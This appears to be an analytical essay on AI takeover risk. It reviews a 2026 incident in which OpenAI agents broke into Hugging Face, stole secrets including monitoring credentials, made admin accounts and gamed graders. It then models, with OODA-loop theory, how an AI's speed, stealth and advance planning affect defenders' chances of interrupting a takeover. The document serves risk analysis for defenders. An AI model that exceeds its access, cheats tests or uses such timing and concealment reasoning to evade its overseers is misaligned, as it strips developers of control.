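Hugging Face didn't need to know who was responsible to defend itself, and neither did DIVD in September. But the agents were still active inside OpenAI six days after Hugging Face locked them out. A victim can end the attack on its own systems, but only whoever runs the AI, or the computers it runs on, can stop the AI itself. That step matters most in an attempted takeover, and here it also took the longest to finish. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

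### How long it took to reconstruct the attack

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because their safety rules did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it switched to an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the attacking agents had encoded much of their traffic.

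A full account took much longer. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, two weeks after the last recorded action. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the length it gave for the campaign. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside report on what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, though the published version gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before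 the alert of 19 July, and the subject is the agents' behaviour, so the main evidence for when OpenAI made its own decisions is still OpenAI's word. The report is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines agree on the days but not always on the hours. For example, the agents took full control of an outside computer on 9 July at 04:01 in Hugging Face's reconstruction and at 11:34 in OpenAI's table, which lists the first confirmed case. Differences of a few hours between the two timelines therefore mean little.

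### Would they have been in time?

The agents were trying to cheat in a test, not to do something irreversible. But suppose one of their steps could not have been undone.

The agents inside Hugging Face gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command. The last recorded action came 46 hours after that command. If administrator access had been the point of no return, Hugging Face would have been about 33 hours too late, and DIVD, at 28 hours, would also have been too late.

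The agents also got at least some of what they wanted. They had copied a large private file from a related test by 17:28 on 12 July, about 21 hours before Hugging Face shut them out. Their main goal is less clear. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation, agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

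How quickly OpenAI caught the agents depends on which alarm one counts from. If it had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have done so nearly two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 19 July, it stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, so it was able to act within two weeks.

Those five and a half hours were still long enough for the agents to do a lot inside OpenAI:

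| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring software raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents have full control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for itself | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test's tasks | 5 h 31 min |
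| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test | 5 h 34 min |

If full control of the machine had been irreversible, OpenAI would have been 98 minutes late. The administrator account lasted until 00:55 the next day. The credentials for the monitoring software are the most worrying for the timing argument, because an AI that could hide its activity from its defenders would delay detection while also shortening the time its own plan needed.

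All three of OpenAI's dated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, as did most of the activity inside Hugging Face. This may be chance, since there were so few events. But an AI could deliberately act on a weekend, and its defenders' average response time would then be a poor guide to how quickly they would respond to it.

### Three cases with fewer dates

Other incidents from 2026 have only a few known dates, which give limits on the delays instead of exact figures:

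| Incident | First unauthorised act | Developer knew | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | In August, 44 to 74 days later | Government told on 10 September, 84 days later |
| Anthropic, three organisations breached | April | By 30 July at the latest | Public disclosure on 30 July, 91 to 120 days later |
| Google, test of its Gemini model | May | By September at the latest | Confirmed in September, 93 to 152 days later |

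The Medicare case, which involved the online portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the only one of the three with separate dates for discovery and notice. OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out, so any irreversible act in that time would have happened before any defender knew there was something to stop. Acting on the alarm of 27 June would also have been too late, since the incident had happened nine days earlier. The government heard 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. If only the government could have limited the damage, those days would count toward the defenders' total time.

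In August, OpenAI was also reviewing its records after the Hugging Face break-in, so the discovery may have come from that review. If it did, the 44 to 74 days mostly reflect when OpenAI decided to look rather than how quickly its alarms work.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took at most 91 to 120 days to detect the breaches. It might have noticed the first one the same day and spent the rest of the time investigating, fixing and deciding what to publish. The number of victims is more informative. If the three breaches were weeks apart, Anthropic had either not noticed the earlier ones or not yet removed the cause. If they all happened within a day or two, even quick detection might not have prevented the third. The agents got into each organisation, so if entry had been the irreversible step, detecting them afterwards would have been too late, however quickly it happened.

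The Gemini case is even less informative about detection. Google's confirmation in September means the delay was at most about five months, but it could have been any shorter time. The dates don't show whether Google's defenders would have been in time.

Counting to the day of disclosure can make detection look slower than it was. Hugging Face cut the agents off after two and a half days, but OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July came ten days after the break-in began. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI named its models one day after connecting them to it.

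### What these times say about a takeover

These agents were noisy, and most of their 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that such noise can help defenders notice an attack but can also bury the actions that matter. Some agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. An AI attempting a takeover would have good reason to avoid crashing a service that people were using. As at DIVD, a careful adversary would probably have taken longer to detect.

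The conditions also made the agents easier to provoke and harder to catch than they would be in a product. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. It says the review system it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, and its production setup can cut the tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. These tests were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own models after it knew what to look for. Even if the results hold up, detection during internal training and testing matters more for takeover risk than detection in the finished product, because a developer's newest and most capable systems spend their first months there and, in this case, the safeguards there were weaker.

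Like the figures for ordinary intrusions, this sample includes only cases that someone detected. The Hugging Face case became known because the agents hit a company that was monitoring its systems and could publish what it saw. OpenAI's investigation also found a separate episode on 26 May, in which agents doing unrelated work had used other people's Hugging Face accounts.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. Without such a log, nobody can say whether 54 days is slow or typical for this kind of incident, because the cases that staff stopped within minutes are missing, as are those nobody has found.

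## Does the side that decides faster win?

On 11 July, the agents inside Hugging Face took an action about every 11 seconds. Two days later, people who worked far more slowly had locked them out. Deciding faster helps most when each side has to keep responding to the other's moves, and much less when one side only has to finish something first. A takeover attempt could involve both kinds of contest.

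People usually trace the idea that the faster decision-maker wins to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who died in 1997. He described conflict as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now called the OODA loop. He explained it in briefings that he kept revising and never turned into a book. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) collects the slides.

### Boyd's loop

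"Patterns of Conflict", the longest of the briefings, starts from air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot could make a pursuer overshoot or stay inside a defender's turn. He then generalised to any conflict, arguing that to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better still, get inside the opponent's loop.

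The loop has four activities:

1. Observation: taking in what is happening.
2. Orientation: making sense of it in the light of experience, culture and new information.
3. Decision: choosing a course of action, which Boyd treats as a hypothesis.
4. Action: carrying it out, which tests the hypothesis and gives the side something new to observe.

Suppose a commander takes 10 hours to act on an observation, and the enemy changes position every 6 hours. Every action is then based on outdated information, and new reports keep contradicting the ones behind the last order. Boyd expects such a commander to over-react to some things and under-react to others, and eventually to collapse into confusion. Richards (2018), an associate of Boyd's, quotes a summary of the idea as changing the situation "faster than the opponent could comprehend".

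A side can get inside its opponent's loop by slowing the opponent down, without speeding up itself. Boyd recommends both shortening one's own time and lengthening the opponent's, for example by disguising activity so that the opponent takes longer to work out what is happening. An AI that hid its traces would lengthen the defenders' detection time, even if it carried out each step at an ordinary pace.

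Boyd calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. In October 1973, Israel's analysts had good observations of the armies on their borders, but their poor orientation led them to misinterpret what they saw. Reading the reports faster would only have brought them to the same wrong conclusion sooner.

In his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing" (1995), Boyd drew arrows from orientation to action both directly and through decision. An experienced pilot who recognises a manoeuvre can respond without stopping to choose. Boyd also wanted commanders and subordinates to share an orientation, since people who see a situation the same way need fewer explicit orders. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, Boyd was still describing a simple sequence in 1989 and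 redrew it when he found a plain circle inadequate.

### Is it true?

Boyd introduces the theory with three examples: American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea, Germany's defeat of France in 1940, and Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe, Uganda. Slightly East of New (2010) reproduces another chart, on which he concludes that "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

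Three victories are weak evidence, particularly when the person proposing the theory picked them. A fair test would also count the fast sides that lost. Germany encircled whole Soviet armies at great speed in 1941 and still lost the war. Other factors, such as better-trained pilots, could also explain the air example. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, says American pilots shot down ten aircraft for each one they lost in Korea but only about one for each one they lost in Vietnam. Anyone who attributes that drop to tempo would have to show that the two sides' loops had changed by a similar amount.

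In *Beyond the Briefing* (2013), the defence analyst James Hasik criticises the historical basis of Boyd's work. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd relied on German generals' self-serving accounts of their own campaigns, and Hammond lists several of those generals among Boyd's reading. Brown says in *Opportunity Lost*, a review of Robinson's book, that Boyd deeply influenced US Marine Corps doctrine. That influence shows that officers found the theory useful, which is weak evidence in its favour.

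Another objection is that quick decisions may be worse ones. Suppose a fast side makes two decisions a day and gets half of them right, while a slow side makes one and gets it right 90 per cent of the time. The fast side averages 1 good decision a day and the slow side 0.9, so the fast side is slightly ahead if mistakes do no harm. But it also averages one bad decision a day, while the slow side averages one every ten days. That would be a bad trade for an AI in the hidden phase of its plan, because any mistake might be the first sign defenders notice.

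The British officer Jim Storr goes further and says that there is no OODA loop. A division apparently takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so its loop should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War of 1991 reacted much faster. Storr argues that armies observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions only now and then. In project-planning terms, he is saying that the activities overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the critical path. A large organisation also has many people at many levels doing all four activities at once, and it isn't obvious which of their loops an enemy would have to get inside.

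Boyd's defenders mostly reply that the critics are attacking a caricature. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations researchers, describes it as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and adds that Boyd abhorred over-simplification. Frans Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War*, the standard guide, treats the loop as a theory of how people and organisations adapt, in which speed is only one part. According to a review on the group blog Chicago Boyz, Osinga had to reconstruct this theory from a few papers, old slides and notes Boyd wrote in the margins of books.

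The defenders also distinguish quickness from raw speed. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an example in which one side uses its understanding of how the other thinks to set up a deception. If the deceived side has the faster loop, it will arrive at the wrong place earlier.

These replies defend the theory, but if orientation matters most, the side that understands the situation better wins, and the theory no longer predicts much about speed. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman find value in Boyd's ideas but propose a different model for strategy. They note that battles of attrition, which Boyd despised, are sometimes unavoidable. In those battles, the side that can absorb more losses can decide slowly and still win.

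The part of Boyd's theory that holds up best is its mechanism, in which a response that arrives after the situation has changed may be useless. Whether that happens depends on how long each side takes to observe, orient, decide and act, and only part of that time is spent thinking.

### What instant thought does to a loop

Suppose that a 10-hour loop contains 4 hours of thought. The other 6 hours go on gathering information, passing on orders and carrying them out. Faster thinking shortens only the 4 hours:

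| Speed of thought | Thinking | Everything else | Whole loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | – |
| 2 times faster | 2 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 24 minutes | 6 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.56 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 14 seconds | 6 hours | Just over 6 hours | 1.67 times |
| Instant | None | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1.67 times |

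Faster thinking can speed up this loop by a factor of at most 1.67. Nearly all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, and any further increase saves at most another 24 minutes.

If Storr is right about overlap, the gain could be even smaller. A commander who can plan the next move during the 6 hours it takes to carry out the last one already has a 6-hour loop, so deciding instantly would save no time.

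The figure of 1.67 could also be too low, because it assumes that the other 6 hours stay the same. A better thinker might need fewer of them. If 3 of the 6 hours go on reconnaissance that a cleverer side could do without, the loop falls to 3 hours, a gain of 3.3 times. That gain comes from thinking better, though a fast mind can also do more thinking in the time available. An AI might also use sensors and machines that gather information and act faster than people do. The gain in any particular loop depends on how much of the remaining time is taken up by steps that can't be shortened.

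### A race and a running contest

The planner's decision speed doesn't affect the 20/12/5 example, because the planner has already decided. Unless something unexpected happens, the planner can follow the prepared plan, and only the defenders have to go through the loop. Their detection time covers observation and orientation, and their response time covers decision and action. The two sides are racing to finish, so speed helps the planner only as much as it shortens the plan's visible steps.

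A running contest is different because each side has to answer the other's moves. Suppose that an AI changes its approach at regular intervals and that defenders need some hours to find and apply a countermeasure, which works only against the current approach. The countermeasure is then in force for whatever remains of the interval:

| Time defenders need to answer | AI changes approach every 10 hours | AI changes approach every 6 hours |
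|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | In force 9 hours out of 10 | In force 5 hours out of 6 |
| 5 hours | In force 5 hours out of 10 | In force 1 hour out of 6 |
| 8 hours | In force 2 hours out of 10 | Always too late |
| 10 hours | Always too late | Always too late |

Here a speedup of only 1.67 times can decide the outcome. Defenders who need 8 hours go from catching each approach near its end to never catching one, which is what Boyd meant by getting inside a loop. The speedup hardly affects defenders who need 1 hour, and those who need 10 were already losing.

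The table depends heavily on the assumption that each countermeasure works against only one approach, but switching off the AI's computers works against all of them. Defenders who need 8 hours to do that will succeed at hour 8, even if the AI has changed its approach by then. A slow side should therefore look for countermeasures that still work after the other side changes its approach, and a fast side has to stop it from finding one.

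Boyd's own examples mix the two contests. A dogfight is a running contest, with each pilot reacting to the other within seconds. The Entebbe raid was closer to a race, because the Israeli force arrived with a rehearsed plan and left after about 90 minutes, before Uganda's army could organise a proper response. The raid shows the value of surprise and preparation, but it is little evidence of whether the Israelis could have made decisions faster than the Ugandans over a week.

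A race can also turn into a running contest when something goes wrong. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a surprise, the chance of avoiding all surprises is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, the planner has to improvise at least once, and its ability to observe and decide quickly matters.

### Which contest is a takeover?

During the hidden phase, the AI can study how its developers test and monitor it and adjust its behaviour, while they don't know they have an opponent to react to. Speed helps it little here, because a burst of unusual activity might give it away.

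Open growth, like the factories in *AI 2027*, is an ongoing contest that moves at the pace of governments and companies. An AI that could draft a perfect proposal in a second would still have to wait months for officials to approve it. Any advantage it has lies in orientation, or how each side interprets the situation. Officials who see the factories as good news won't try to counter them, however quickly they can decide.

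Speed matters most once defenders have recognised the attack and are trying to contain it, because each time they close one route, the AI looks for another. In July, OpenAI quickly rebuilt the service that its agents had taken over, but left them free to get back onto the internet.

The final strike in *AI 2027* is purely a race between the AI's prepared plan and the human response. A shutdown is also a race, but the defenders carry out the prepared plan. If they have rehearsed it, the AI has to notice, understand and respond before the power goes off.

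How much an AI gains from deciding faster again depends on the order of events. If it must win a long contest before it can begin a short race, it has to keep deciding faster than people for months, while they need only one good response. A good plan matters more than fast decisions for an AI that can start the race immediately.

### How fast AI agents go round the loop

Security companies have begun to measure how agents perform against active defenders. In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike describes an attack by a group the company calls Vault Panda. An agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every 3 seconds, and Meyers says CrowdStrike watched it "learn in real time". An agent that uses the result of each command to choose the next completes Boyd's whole loop each time. But each command also gave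 defenders a chance to detect the agent, although 1,100 commands passing through the same sensor give far fewer than 1,100 independent chances.

Sam Rubin of Unit 42, which investigates break-ins for the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* that an attacker's agents exploited 50 weaknesses and attack paths in one organisation within 10 hours. Rubin says people would have needed a couple of weeks. By that estimate, the agents were about 34 times as fast as people working round the clock, or 8 times as fast as people working 40 hours a week.

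Both figures are far above 1.67. If the agents took the same steps one at a time, an eightfold speedup would mean that people had been spending at least seven eighths of their time on things an agent can do almost instantly, such as reading, thinking and typing. Running many steps at once would also explain some of the speedup. Either way, the contest takes place entirely on computers, and it would be a mistake to apply the speedup to steps that involve building something or persuading a committee. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and Rubin's figure for people is an estimate.

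Such speed seems to take little engineering. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports on four groups that CrowdStrike studied. Two of them connected their AI models to other software in quite simple ways and still broke into many organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that such campaigns are limited by the budget for running the models rather than the difficulty of the engineering.

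Defenders can use AI to reach the same speed. Underhill (2026), in *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*, reports that CrowdStrike handles more than 100,000 alerts a week, or about one every 6 seconds, using agents that follow its human analysts' procedures. People take part in some decisions and check a sample of the rest. This speeds up the recognition of routine cases, but cases that fit no procedure, which are likely to include new kinds of attack, still move at human speed.

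### Predicting instead of reacting

White (2026), of the US Army War College, thinks armed forces are replacing the observe-orient-decide-act loop altogether. First, sensors merge observation and orientation into one automatic picture, like the one on an F-35 pilot's visor. Software then forecasts the enemy's next move. Finally, the system acts by itself once its confidence in a forecast crosses a threshold, as automatic guns on warships already do against incoming missiles. People set the threshold beforehand and make no decisions in the moment.

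Predicting an opponent's move can save more time than thinking instantly. In the 10-hour loop, gathering information and acting take 6 hours, and this work normally starts after the opponent has moved. A side that predicts the move correctly can start early and have its response ready when the move comes. For defenders against an AI, that would mean acting before there was any sign to detect.

A wrong prediction starts the same 6-hour process when there is no threat. White warns that an enemy could feed such a system false signals, and that a model trained on past events will miss new ones. Two predictive systems might also set each other off. White's example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The crash also shows how people can cope with a loop that runs faster than they can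 react, because an automatic five-second halt in a key futures market gave prices a chance to recover. White wants commanders to demand near-certainty before a system acts in an ambiguous crisis, and to have it hold back by default when its prediction is uncertain.

White describes Boyd's idea as out-cycling the enemy, the reading that Boyd's defenders reject. A commenter on White's essay objects that the automatic picture only improves observation. Orientation includes noticing that something doesn't fit and being willing to throw out the old explanation, and a faster picture may lead people to skip that.

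In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, human judgement about what matters in a war, and what is worth risking for it, will become more valuable. This is less reassuring about a takeover than about armies that use AI as a tool, because in a takeover the AI would have its own goals and supply its own judgement, good or bad.

An AI's loop has weak points too. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that AI agents act on web pages, messages and files that other people can write, and can't reliably tell information from instructions. An opponent who plants the right text gets inside the agent's loop more literally than Boyd meant, and a faster agent only acts on the false text sooner. Defenders might use this against a hostile AI, at least until it became good at spotting such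 tricks. But the hostile AI could do the same to the defenders' monitoring agents, which read text it can write.

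## How much is faster thinking worth to an AI attempting a takeover?

Faster thinking helps an AI avoid interruption only if it shortens the time left in the plan after a sign that defenders could have used. Saving several days of thought in most parts of a plan doesn't change the defenders' chances of stopping it, but saving 3 days after such a sign can cut those chances by more than half. Faster preparation has a separate benefit because it gives people fewer months to discover the plan.

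### Three days saved

Take the plan whose signs appear 20, 12 and 5 days before completion, with defenders who need 10 days and a probability of interruption (P_I) of 0.65. Suppose that a planner working at human speed would spend 3 days somewhere in this plan just thinking, that nothing else can go on in the meantime, and that the AI can do the same thinking instantly. The gain depends on where the 3 days were:

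| Where the AI saves 3 days | Days left at each sign | Signs that count | P_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20, 12, 5 | First two | 0.65 |
| In the hidden phase | 20, 12, 5 | First two | 0.65 |
| Between the first and second signs | 17, 12, 5 | First two | 0.65 |
| Between the second and third signs | 17, 9, 5 | First only | 0.30 |
| After the third sign | 17, 9, 2 | First only | 0.30 |

In the last two rows, the second sign appears with 9 days left, a day too late for defenders who need 10. If they cut the time they need to 8 days, the sign comes early enough again and P_I returns to 0.65. A 2-day improvement by the defenders therefore cancels a 3-day improvement by the AI.

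P_I falls in steps because the second sign originally left the defenders only 2 days to spare. If the AI saves less than 2 days after that sign, it gains nothing. Once it has saved 2 days, the sign is useless to the defenders and P_I drops by 35 percentage points to 0.30. P_I stays there until the AI has saved 10 days since the first sign, then falls to zero.

The AI doesn't have to think very fast to reach the threshold. Suppose the last 12 days consist of 3 days of thinking and 9 days of other work:

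| Speed of thought | Thinking time | Days left at the second sign | P_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 3 days | 12 | 0.65 |
| 2 times faster | 1.5 days | 10.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 times faster | 1 day | 10 | 0.30 |
| 10 times faster | 7 hours | 9.3 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 times faster | 26 seconds | Just over 9 | 0.30 |

An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person does no better here than one that thinks 3 times as fast. If the AI had spent only a day and a half of the last 12 days thinking, even instant thought would not have helped it. How much of the visible phase an AI spends thinking may therefore matter more than how fast it can think.

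These sharp steps depend on fixed times. If the defenders might need anything from 6 to 14 days, with every length equally likely, P_I starts at 0.56 and the 3 days the AI saves lower it to 0.43. Each day saved after the second sign lowers P_I by about 4 percentage points. An AI that didn't know how long the defenders needed would be in much the same position even if the real threshold was sharp, so it would have reason to save every day it could.

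### A shorter preparation

Time saved in the hidden phase does not change P_I, but it lowers the risk that somebody discovers the plan early. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month, cutting preparation from 36 months to 6 raises the AI's chance of staying undiscovered from 0.48 to 0.89.

Multiplying that by the chance of avoiding interruption gives the AI's overall chance, if defenders who interrupt the plan always stop it:

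| Preparation | P_I of 0.65 | P_I of 0.30 (3 days saved late in the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 6 months | 0.31 | 0.62 |

At a monthly rate of 2 per cent, saving 30 months of preparation raises the AI's chance of success slightly less than saving 3 days after the second sign. At 5 per cent, the order reverses, with the 30 months raising its chance from 0.06 to 0.26 and the 3 days raising it to 0.11.

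Faster thinking can shorten a 36-month takeover plan to 6 months only if at least 30 of those months are spent thinking. If half are, even instant thought leaves an 18-month plan, and the AI's chance of staying undiscovered rises to 0.70 instead of 0.89.

The calculation also assumes that the risk of discovery builds up with time, but the risk may instead come from the AI's actions, such as leaving an odd entry in a log. In that case, an AI that fitted the same actions into 6 months would face a risk of about 11 per cent a month instead of 2, and would still have a 0.48 chance of staying undiscovered.

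The risk of replacement by a newer model does depend on how much calendar time passes. With a 3 per cent monthly chance of replacement or retraining, the AI has a 0.33 chance of lasting 36 months and a 0.83 chance of lasting 6. This gives the AI a much stronger reason to prepare quickly, at least if the newer model wouldn't carry on with the plan.

### The case for speed

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses this to explain why even perfect brakes may not be enough. At 20 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, so no brakes could prevent a collision with something 25 metres ahead.

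The argument has four steps. AI may change technology and society very quickly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so they have less control when change is faster. Events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them. If people don't help choose the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

The analogy fits the timing argument well when applied to a single takeover plan. The driver's reaction corresponds to detecting the plan and deciding what to do, and braking corresponds to carrying out the response. The outcome depends on how far away the obstacle is when it first becomes visible. The car's speed over the previous hundred kilometres doesn't affect the outcome, just as the length of the hidden phase doesn't affect P_I.

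AI Impacts distinguishes several things that might speed up. One is how fast AI systems act compared with the people they replace, which is the speed shown in the tables above. Another is how fast AI produces other new technologies, which could shorten the 9 days of physical work in the example. Once the thinking takes no time, that work is the only part left to shorten.

A third is how fast new AI systems arrive, which affects the defenders more than the plan. The page quotes Joe Carlsmith, who worries that little time might pass between the first serious warnings and the development of highly capable AI agents. People would then have little time to act on what they learned from the warnings. In the example, the defenders would still need 10 days because they had never had a chance to practise.

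One objection AI Impacts lists is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. That might be a good reply to worries about rapid change in general, but it is weaker against a takeover plan, because a problem that somebody is working to make worse is unlikely to go away if ignored.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours, and has time to order another cup and read some scientific papers before the first one lands. A fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes to such a mind, so "several hours" is a little high. A mind running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

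Yudkowsky's picture is similar, but his AI waits, hiding any hostile activity while it raises its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 per cent and then to 99.9999 per cent. People might go about their lives for a week after they had already lost, and the attack itself would take seconds. For the AI, that week might amount to millions of years of thinking.

In Yudkowsky's story, the defenders lose because the visible phase lasts seconds, and they would also lose to a slow AI that carried out the same plan. All the extra thinking happens in the hidden phase, where it can only help by producing a better plan. Thinking speed therefore matters a great deal if an AI needs it to find such a plan before its developers replace it, and much less if a patient AI could find the plan at human speed.

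### Waiting for the physical world

In Bostrom's story, a fast mind can order a new teacup before the old one lands, but it still has to wait for the delivery. Moving things faster also takes more energy. A machine that moves 100 times as fast has 10,000 times as much kinetic energy, so a quicker controller alone can't make existing machines work 100 times as fast.

A hundredfold speedup in thinking is easier to defend than the 10-millionfold speedup people sometimes infer from roughly how much faster transistors switch than neurons fire. That ratio is a poor estimate because an AI system needs a huge number of operations for each thought and has to get rid of the heat they produce. In the example, a hundredfold speedup would cut the 3 days of thinking to 43 minutes, well past the point where more speed stops helping.

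Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that AI could become superhuman very suddenly. He expects this to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain than today's language models do. Once such an AI is doing anything impressive, he thinks developers might need between zero and 30 person-years of research to make it superhuman. The change from seeming irrelevant to being superhuman would take two years at most and might happen within a week. He compares the result to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who could do months or years of thinking in a day.

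Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* think the physical world would hold back a fast-thinking AI. One considers logistics the most important question about how fast AI could take off, except for how much smarter an AI can get without more computing power. Another doubts that a mind a hundred times as smart as a person would gain as much from a day of reading everything on a subject as a mind twice as smart would.

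Byrnes replies that a superhuman AI wouldn't need to know everything at the start, because it could learn what it needed much faster than any person. It could also get around slow experiments by running a great many at once. That works for independent experiments, but if each one depends on the result of the last, they have to run in sequence. People would also probably notice somebody running a hundred thousand experiments.

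Byrnes's better reply is that an AI could seize things that already exist. Taking over existing computers is much quicker than building new ones. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used up or closed off. He thinks weaker AI systems wouldn't use up these opportunities first, because a more capable AI would find new ones in the same world.

The timing argument makes much of this disagreement less important. One commenter accepts that an AI cut off from the electricity grid could rebuild supply chains only "painfully and slowly", and still counts it as an existential threat. If the rebuilding comes after the point of no return, its slowness doesn't help the defenders. Slow physical work in the hidden phase raises the AI's risk of discovery but gives the defenders no extra time to respond. Slow work protects them fully only if the AI has to do it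 after a sign they can detect and before they lose the ability to stop it. The 9 days in the example fall within that period, and no amount of thinking removes them.

The sudden rise in AI ability that Byrnes expects doesn't by itself shorten the visible phase of a takeover either. It mainly gives defenders fewer early signs and leaves them unprepared, because he expects the new AI to become superhuman before anybody has put it into use. By his own estimate, more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect today's language models to lead smoothly to superhuman AI. If they are right, defenders will probably see more failed attempts and near misses first, like those of summer 2026.

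### Does planning ahead make speed unnecessary?

An AI that thinks no faster than a person could get the same benefit as an instant thinker by doing its 3 days of thinking in the hidden phase. At a 2 per cent monthly risk of discovery, 3 more days of preparation add only about 0.2 percentage points to its chance of being discovered, while P_I falls from 0.65 to 0.30. The AI gains much more than it loses by thinking ahead, which suggests that speed during the visible phase is mostly a substitute for planning.

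However, a plan can go wrong even if the AI has done its thinking beforehand. Suppose this preparation lets it finish 9 days after the second sign. Those 9 days include 8 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of a surprise, and a planner at human speed needs 2 days to revise the plan after each one. A single surprise delays completion to 11 days after the second sign, which again gives the defenders enough time. The chance of at least one surprise is 34 per cent, so P_I averages 0.42. An AI that could rethink the plan within a day would keep P_I at 0.30.

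In this case, improvising quickly is worth 12 percentage points, about a third of what the AI gained by planning ahead. It is worth less if the surprises are physical. If a delivery fails to arrive, a fast-thinking AI can choose another supplier sooner but still has to wait for the second delivery.

Faster thinking could be worth much more once the defenders have noticed and begun causing surprises on purpose, but that gain would affect P_N, the defenders' chance of winning the fight, and not P_I.

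### Speed or judgement

An AI working at human speed could spend an extra year preparing a plan whose first detectable sign appears only 9 days before completion. Defenders who need 10 days to respond are always too late, so P_I is zero. The AI's overall chance of success is therefore its chance of staying undiscovered through 48 months of preparation, which is 0.38. That is better than the 0.34 it would get by saving 3 days in the original plan, or the 0.31 it would get by preparing in 6 months.

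*More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Ruthenis that in a conflict of this kind, an AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) would probably make many slow, secret moves that never set off a collective alarm. The AI wins by knowing which moves people will ignore, so it doesn't have to make them quickly. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were fast but drew attention to themselves by crashing a service.

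The opposing argument is that speed improves judgement. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast can give each decision 100 times as much thought, look for mistakes, and compare many more plans before choosing one. More copies of the AI can examine many plans side by side, but they can't shorten a line of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, makes the related point that developers can use extra computing power either to run more AI researchers or to let each one reason for longer.

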